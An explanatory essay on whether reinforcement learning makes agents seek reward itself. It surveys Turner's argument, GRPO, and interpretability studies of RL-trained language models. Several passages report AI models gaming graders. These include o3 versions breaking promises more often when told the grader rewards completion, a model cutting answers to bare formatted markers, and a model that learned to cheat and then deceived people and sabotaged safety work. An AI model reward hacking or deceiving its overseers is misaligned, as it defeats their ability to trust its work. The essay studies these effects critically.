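Instead of the coin or the end of the level, an agent might pursue the reward itself, whatever produces it. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alexander Turner, who later supervised the maze study, argues that reinforcement learning will not generally produce such agents. He limits the claim to policy-gradient methods that use no model of the world, such as PPO and REINFORCE. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

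His argument starts from the fact that, in these methods, reward makes the actions that led to it more likely. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do that, such as recognising rubbish and carrying it. The robot may later learn that the button causes the reward, but training has never strengthened any computation aimed at the button. A robot that already cares about tidy rooms would have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to care about the button instead.

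Turner also answers two common arguments for the opposite view. Proofs that some algorithms eventually find the policy with the most reward rely on conditions that do not hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. And although training selects agents that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, for example, training also selects agents that reach red objects.

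The CoinRun agent fits this account, since it pursued something that had merely accompanied reward. But it is an easy case because the agent had little opportunity to form a concept of reward. Its network had no memory, and its only input was the screen image, which did not show the reward signal. It is harder to say what an agent would do if it understood its own training.

One reply is that Turner's claim covers too few algorithms. *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's view that reward is the optimisation target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. An agent that plans by calculating the expected reward of each course of action chooses actions for their reward. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes this calculation perfectly, but doubts that practical search with a trained network would have the same result. Some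 of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish the algorithm from the agent it produces. PPO, for example, adjusts a policy to increase reward, whatever the policy itself aims at.

Another reply is that optimisation favours whichever policy scores best, and reward does not always accompany the intended outcome. Suppose an automatic grader scores 1,000 tasks at one point each, and in 20 of them it wrongly rewards a bad answer and rejects a good one. An agent that does every task as intended earns 980 points, while one that correctly predicts the grader earns 1,000. Like the 2 per cent of CoinRun levels with a moved coin, these 20 tasks separate the two goals, but they train the agent away from the one its designers intended. Turner's point about selection holds only where the two goals earn the same reward.

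A capable learner may also have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins. A language model, for example, has read about rewards and graders, so reinforcement learning could strengthen its thoughts about them from the start. Turner admitted in 2025 that he had not understood this when he wrote the essay.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a model acts on its beliefs about the grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training and were saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents stating the reverse. They then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking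 an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

On coding tasks, too, the models' tendency to follow the grader's preferences rose during training, while their responses to conflicts between other parties changed comparatively little. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a capable model more sensitive to what it believes earns reward, but weaker evidence that o3 is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. When the documents stated that the grader rewards honesty, the later version usually kept its promise instead of completing the task, as a reward optimiser would. But Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents also made the models more honest generally.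 The test also cannot distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else.

More varied training is also less likely to prevent this goal than the goal of running to the end of the level. Designers can move the coin, but a model that correctly predicts how it will be graded earns full reward wherever they put it. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model can behave in training exactly like one that has learned the intended goal, in which case no reward can distinguish the two.

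## Language models after reinforcement learning

A language model has learned far more before reinforcement learning begins than the agents in CoinRun or the cheese maze had. It has been trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text, which includes worked mathematics, code and advice on passing exams. Developers then train this base model, often after teaching it to follow instructions, on problems whose answers a program can check. A correct final answer usually earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. AlphaZero began with random weights, so its network learned everything from its own games. When a language model improves, though, reward may have taught it something new or only led it to use what it had already learned.

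### How one training step works

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a policy-gradient method that does without a critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and the group's average reward replaces the critic's estimate of value. An answer with reward r gets the advantage

A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

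Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes every token of the two correct answers more likely and every token of the other six less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
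|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight answers are wrong or all eight are right, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Most of the learning therefore comes from problems the model solves some of the time.

The group's average serves as a baseline, like the young finch's expectation of how well it will sing. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the signal is as uniform as a burst of dopamine. If a correct answer contains a mistake that the model later fixes, training strengthens both the mistake and the fix, and only a comparison across many answers can separate them.

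The starting model limits what can be learned from reward. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸. That is 83 per cent when p is 20 per cent, but only about 4 per cent when p is 0.5 per cent.

### What changed inside a small model

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked the internal activity of a model with 1.5 billion weights while it learned mathematics by GRPO. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few fixed patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. The dictionary had 12,288 features, of which 32 were active at a time. Dictionaries trained separately on each version of the model would number their features differently, so the researchers trained one dictionary on pooled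 activity from the starting model and all the later versions.

Over 600 training steps, only about ten features changed substantially. The largest change in any feature was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27, the last layer studied out of 28. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic signs, typesetting marks, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step. Those that weakened responded to the things and units mentioned in a problem, and to connecting text.

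Calling the change "small" needs some qualification. By the end of training, the set of active features overlapped with the original set by only 72 per cent. The dictionary captured only about half of the variation in the network's activity, so it could have missed a new feature. The main measurements also come from the last token of the question, before the model has written any of its answer.

The emphasis on formatting makes sense because an answer earned a reward of 1 only if it was correct and enclosed in a required marker. Du and colleagues therefore scored the model in three ways. Strict accuracy requires both the right answer and the marker, lenient accuracy requires only the right answer, and the last column below counts how often the model used the marker, whether or not the answer was right. To test whether the strengthened features caused the improvement, they also added the features'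 patterns to the starting model's activity in layer 27 without changing any weights, a technique called steering.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Starting model, steered at strength 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Starting model, steered at strength 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

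At the right strength, steering did as well as training, since the difference between 0.192 and 0.175 is well within the margin of error. According to the paper's abstract, steering recovers about 80 per cent of the gain, but in these figures it recovers all of it. Most of the improvement came from putting answers the model could already find into a form the grader accepted.

Longer training had a larger effect. The researchers restarted from the point where progress seemed to have stopped and trained for another 2,000 steps without lowering the learning rate. Lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 for the starting model to 0.408, and the model used the marker in 98 per cent of its answers. Strict accuracy also reached 0.408, and it could hardly have passed 0.300 if only the formatting had improved.

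Another experiment suggests where the additional gain might come from. When Du and colleagues removed a set of features that were active during arithmetic from the trained model, its accuracy on school mathematics under lenient scoring fell from 0.358 to 0.242. Removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than 0.01. But adding the arithmetic features to the starting model raised its accuracy by only 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from training. These features stayed active throughout an answer in the trained model but faded in the starting model. Training seems to have helped the model keep a computation going, an effect that adding the features at a constant strength does not reproduce.

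### Worked solutions compared with reward

The usual alternative to reinforcement learning is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict each token of solutions from another source, often a stronger model. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) took two base models, with 4 billion and 7 billion weights, and trained copies of each in both ways on the same mathematical problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on mathematics and on two subjects that the training did not cover.

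| Model and test | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, mathematics | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 |
| 4 billion, common sense | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 |
| 4 billion, science | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 |
| 7 billion, mathematics | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| 7 billion, common sense | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| 7 billion, science | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |

To compare the models' features, the researchers trained a crosscoder, a version of the sparse autoencoder that builds one dictionary for several models. Each feature has a separate pattern in each model, and the size of the pattern shows how much that model uses the feature. The measure is

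size in the trained model / (size in the base model + size in the trained model)

A feature that the base and trained models use equally scores 0.5, and one that only the trained model uses scores 1. Most features scored close to 0.5 after either kind of training. But supervised fine-tuning produced many features above 0.8 and left many base-model features nearly unused, while reinforcement learning produced few of either kind.

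The 50 features most specific to the supervised model appeared early and mostly stayed the same. The 50 most specific to the model trained by reinforcement learning changed almost completely from one saved version to the next and settled only towards the end.

The training objectives help to explain this. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce text it might never have written on its own, so it has to represent whatever distinguishes that text. Reinforcement learning makes some of the model's own answers more likely than others, and the model already has the features that produce those answers.

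Shi and colleagues also looked for features that carry the benefit from mathematics to other subjects. They took questions that the trained model got right and the base model got wrong, and kept the features that were more active in the trained model on every test. This left 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one. Switching these features off made the trained models fail between 14 and 46 per cent of the questions. Amplifying them in the base models led those models to answer between 12 and 56 per cent correctly.

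These figures are less impressive than they sound. The researchers chose questions on which the trained models could only get worse and the base models could only get better. The tests are multiple choice, so a base model that guessed again among four options would get a quarter of the questions right, and several of the reported gains are close to that. The common-sense test has five options, and the smaller base model's score of 20.1 per cent is what guessing would give. Its large improvement may therefore come as much from learning how to answer as from better reasoning, as with the marker in the experiment by Du and colleagues.

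Reinforcement learning also tends to change fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning does. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared publicly available models with the ones they started from. Reinforcement learning had left between 47 and 86 per cent of the weights practically unchanged, compared with 2 to 60 per cent for supervised fine-tuning. The models also differed in their data and length of training, so the type of training may not explain the whole difference.

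Similar rewards did not produce similar weight changes. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of models trained from the same starting weights to do mathematics by reinforcement learning. In nearly every layer, their weight changes were almost at right angles, so they had practically nothing in common. Merging the weights of two such models worsened performance, whereas merging two supervised models improved it. Feature changes may be more similar than weight changes. When Du and colleagues trained one starting model with four reinforcement learning algorithms, the changes in its features had an average correlation of 0.42.

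### Does reward add ability or only draw it out?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started much of this dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Models trained by reinforcement learning outperformed their base models at small k, but the base models caught up at large k. This suggests that reward makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without giving it new ones.

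An invented example with two problems shows how a base model can even overtake the trained one:

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 30% | 95% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average over both, one attempt | 16% | 47.5% |
| Average over both, 256 attempts | 99.7% | 50% |

Training has made the model three times as reliable, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

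Du and colleagues ran a similar test on another model, which had 1.5 billion weights and specialised in mathematics. They found 29 school-level problems that it got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once. But it solved them in 23.5 per cent of single attempts on average, so the test provides little evidence about problems that a base model solves once in a million attempts.

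A reward may not have to be correct to improve a model's performance. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that random or incorrect rewards could improve mathematical performance in the Qwen family of models, but not consistently in other families. If a random reward improves performance, the improvement must come from something the model already had.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of random rewards depends on the training problems. A Qwen model specialised in mathematics improved after random rewards on 100 mathematical problems. After random rewards on 10,000 varied conversations, it barely improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another. OLMo 3, a model from a different family, fell from 86 to about 32 per cent on school mathematics after random rewards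 on 100 mathematical problems, while its scores in other areas hardly changed. With random rewards on a broad set of problems, it eventually got worse in every area tested.

Clay and colleagues explain that random rewards most often reinforce the answers a model already gives most often, which helps if those answers are correct. The explanation seems incomplete, because random rewards that fall below the average also weaken those answers most often, and the two effects should cancel over many steps. Something else must make the strengthening outweigh the weakening, perhaps the limits that many algorithms place on how far one update can move a probability.

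They then tested whether a better reward could teach a rare behaviour. In one task the model had to produce a particular film quotation, and in the other it had to solve a competition problem about counting pairs of whole numbers. The reward either required complete success or gave partial credit. For the quotation, the model earned more credit the fewer edits its text needed to match. For the competition problem, another language model gave credit for each of five steps towards the solution.

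| Task and starting model | Success before training | After rewarding only complete success | After partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation, 1.7 billion weights | 0.5% | 10% | Nearly 50% |
| Competition problem, 7 billion weights | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Same problem, after training to suppress the solution | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Clay and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach behaviours that the base model almost never produces, and that its apparent limits come from rewarding only complete success. The result for the competition problem is striking, and some of the model's solutions combined steps differently from the solution used in supervised training. But a model that succeeds 3.9 per cent of the time has about a 92 per cent chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, so by the standard of the 64-attempt test, the ability was already there. Where success was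 absent, the model learned to earn more partial credit but produced no correct answers. The five steps also came from the known solution, so the reward supplied information that checking only final answers would not.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled more tightly what the model knew beforehand. They invented an arithmetic in which 11 symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10 and results wrap around after 10. An evaluation problem gives a starting number and a list of operations. For example, starting from 7, adding 3 and multiplying by 2 gives 20, which wraps around to 9. An inversion problem gives the result, 9, and asks for the starting number.

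Before reinforcement learning, the researchers taught copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights to solve problems of two to five operations. Some copies learned only to work forward through the operations, which suits evaluation. Others learned only to work backward, which suits inversion. A third group learned both methods without being told which suits which problem. The researchers then trained the copies with GRPO, using a reward for correct final answers, and tested them on problems of six to nine operations. The table shows the percentage solved at the first attempt.

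| Methods taught | Problem | Before GRPO | After GRPO on short problems | After GRPO on long problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Evaluation | 97.1 | 91.7 | 99.3 |
| Forward | Inversion | 10.7 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Backward | Evaluation | 11.9 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| Backward | Inversion | 38.9 | 25.6 | 96.0 |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3 | 91.5 | 97.1 |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1 | 32.2 | 94.1 |

With reward, models that knew both methods learned within about 40 steps which one to use for which problem. Models also became better at carrying out a method they knew, but more slowly and only when they trained on long problems. The rise from 38.9 to 96.0 per cent on inversion shows that reward can add a lot of skill. But no model invented the method it had not learned.

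The low scores may explain this. Guessing among 11 symbols succeeds 9 per cent of the time, and a model with the wrong method did hardly better. At that rate, more than half of all groups of eight guesses contain at least one correct answer. Reward would then mostly have reinforced lucky guesses, which give a model no direction in which to improve.

Lucky guesses also inflate pass@k. A model that only guessed would get almost any of these problems right at least once in 64 attempts. A correct final answer among many attempts is therefore weak evidence that a model can reason, especially when there are few possible answers.

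Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a similar limit when they chained several problems together. GRPO taught models that had already seen chains of two to solve chains of three to five. It did not improve models that could solve the separate parts but had never seen a chain. This conflicts with other research from 2025, in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills they already had. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' runs lasted at most 1,000 steps, so they do not show what much longer training would do. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) report in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning extends the range of problems a model can solve, and the longer run by Du and colleagues also suggests this.

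The dispute is partly about what counts as an ability the model already has. A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any solution. The 0.5 per cent chance of producing the film quotation rises to about 27 per cent over 64 attempts and 99 per cent over 1,024. The claim that reward "only draws out" an ability means little without a limit on the number of attempts. With a realistic limit, the evidence suggests that short training mostly selects among behaviours the model already produces, while longer training on harder problems can make the model much better at those problems. None of these controlled experiments shows reward creating a method from nothing.

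### Neurons that predict success

A model that solves problems for reward could benefit from information about how well it is doing. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for this information in single neurons (individual numbers in the model's hidden activity). They used TD learning to train a probe to estimate value, the chance that the model's answer will be correct. They then removed the inputs the probe relied on least. In many models and layers, the probe predicted success about as well from less than 1 per cent of the neurons as from all of them.

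The probe's accuracy is the probability that it gives a higher value to a problem the model will solve than to one it will fail, so guessing would score 0.5. Before the models wrote anything, the probe scored 0.67 on average across four models and two tests, compared with 0.62 for a prediction from question length alone. For one model, question length was the better predictor on both tests. After the models finished their answers, the probe mostly scored above 0.8.

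This representation of likely success seems to come from learning to predict text rather than from reinforcement learning. The researchers ran the same procedure on a base model and on two models that others had trained from it with reinforcement learning. About 44 per cent of the neurons selected in the base model were also selected in each of the others, compared with the 1 per cent expected by chance.

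Xu and colleagues tested whether the model depends on these neurons by setting 1 per cent of the neurons in a single layer to zero. The model originally solved 75.2 per cent of a set of mathematical problems.

| Layer | Value neurons set to zero | Random neurons set to zero | Neurons chosen by a probe for the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% |
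| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% |

Removing the value neurons in layer 2 hardly affected the recall of facts. Scores changed from 42.6 to 46.2 per cent on one test and from 27.2 to 24.2 per cent on another. The researchers take this as a sign that the neurons are specific to reward, but the neurons might be important for long calculations for reasons unrelated to value. A mathematical solution has many steps, and small errors accumulate. If damage made each step fail 1 per cent of the time, a 100-step solution would succeed only 37 per cent of the time, while a one-step answer would succeed 99 per cent of the time.

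Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. They warn that probes trained on different sets of answers might select different neurons, and that some of the selected neurons may simply have unusually large activity, which networks often need to function. In layer 2, removing neurons that other researchers had identified as unusually large or influential did much less damage than removing the selected neurons, but this doesn't rule out this explanation for the other layers. Xu and colleagues have not tested models with more than 32 billion weights or tasks without a clear reward.

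They also looked for neurons that follow the prediction error. They split each solution into paragraphs and had the model finish it several times from the end of each one. The share of correct endings estimates the value at that point, and the change in value from one paragraph to the next is the prediction error, or TD error. For example, if two of eight endings are correct when the model starts just before a paragraph and seven of eight are correct when it starts just after, the error is 0.875 − 0.25 = +0.625, ignoring discounting. If the paragraph contains a mistake, the error is negative.

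Again, a small share of the neurons, which the researchers call "dopamine neurons", predicted the errors about as well as all the neurons together. In their examples, one such neuron's activity rises when the model finds a crucial step and falls when it goes wrong. However, the correlation between predicted and actual errors was weak, averaging 0.28 across all layers of one model, even after leaving out every paragraph with an error smaller than 0.3. The predictions were still useful. When each of three models wrote four versions of each paragraph and the probe from the best layer chose among them, accuracy averaged 72.3 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent for a random choice.

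The model's "dopamine neurons" resemble those in animals in the information they carry, but not in their effect on learning. In animals, dopamine appears to change the strength of connections, and stimulating dopamine neurons with light can change what a finch sings later. A language model's weights stay fixed while it writes, and GRPO calculates its learning signal outside the network from the rewards for a group of answers, without using the "dopamine neurons". Xu and colleagues themselves say the analogy does not establish a biological correspondence.

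The neurons may follow value rather than error. A paragraph that raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.9 has a large positive error, but it also ends at a high value. A neuron that follows error should respond strongly to this paragraph and hardly at all to one that begins and ends at 0.9, while a neuron that follows value should respond equally to both. The researchers excluded paragraphs with small errors, which are the cases that would best distinguish the two possibilities.

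### Does the model represent its grader?

A model can satisfy its grader without representing it. In one long run by Du and colleagues, the average answer to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to nine because the model had learned to write only the final answer in its marker. The reward stayed high, so this was a mild form of reward hacking, which means getting reward in a way the designers did not intend. The same model still wrote solutions of normal length on other sets of problems. It had learned what was rewarded on the training problems, and it did not need any idea of a grader to learn that.

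It is similarly unclear what the value neurons represent. In mathematics the grader rewards correct answers, so a neuron that predicts correctness also predicts the grader's verdict, just as running to the end of a CoinRun level also led to the coin. Separating the two would require tasks in which the grader makes predictable mistakes. If the neurons' activity followed the verdict even when it was wrong, the model would be representing something about its grader. Xu and colleagues only hypothesise a link between these neurons and models that adapt their behaviour to evaluations.

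The experiment on OpenAI's o3 by Højmark and colleagues gives more direct evidence, because the model's behaviour came to depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The experiment does not show where the network represents that belief.

Learning to reward hack can also change how a model behaves in very different tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where such cheating earned reward. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to deceive people about its aims, cooperate with harmful requests and sabotage work on AI safety, although training had rewarded none of this.

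How far the misconduct spread depended on how the researchers described the cheating. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the other misconduct largely disappeared. Reward had reinforced much the same actions in both cases. A likely explanation is that the model had learned from human writing to associate forbidden cheating with other bad behaviour, so rewarding the cheating strengthened the rest. This result fits Turner's argument that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, since the same action can come from different computations. Because the researchers had deliberately taught the model how to cheat, the experiment shows how such behaviour can spread but not how often it arises in ordinary training.

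A capable agent might also investigate its scorer. Suppose an agent in a cybersecurity test spends most of its effort finding out how the scorer works rather than doing the task. To do this, it must in some sense represent that it has a scorer, which the CoinRun agent never had to do. But it might study the scorer because it values a high score, or because it wants to know what the task requires. Both motives could produce the same investigation, and they would lead to different behaviour only when getting a high score differed from completing the task properly.
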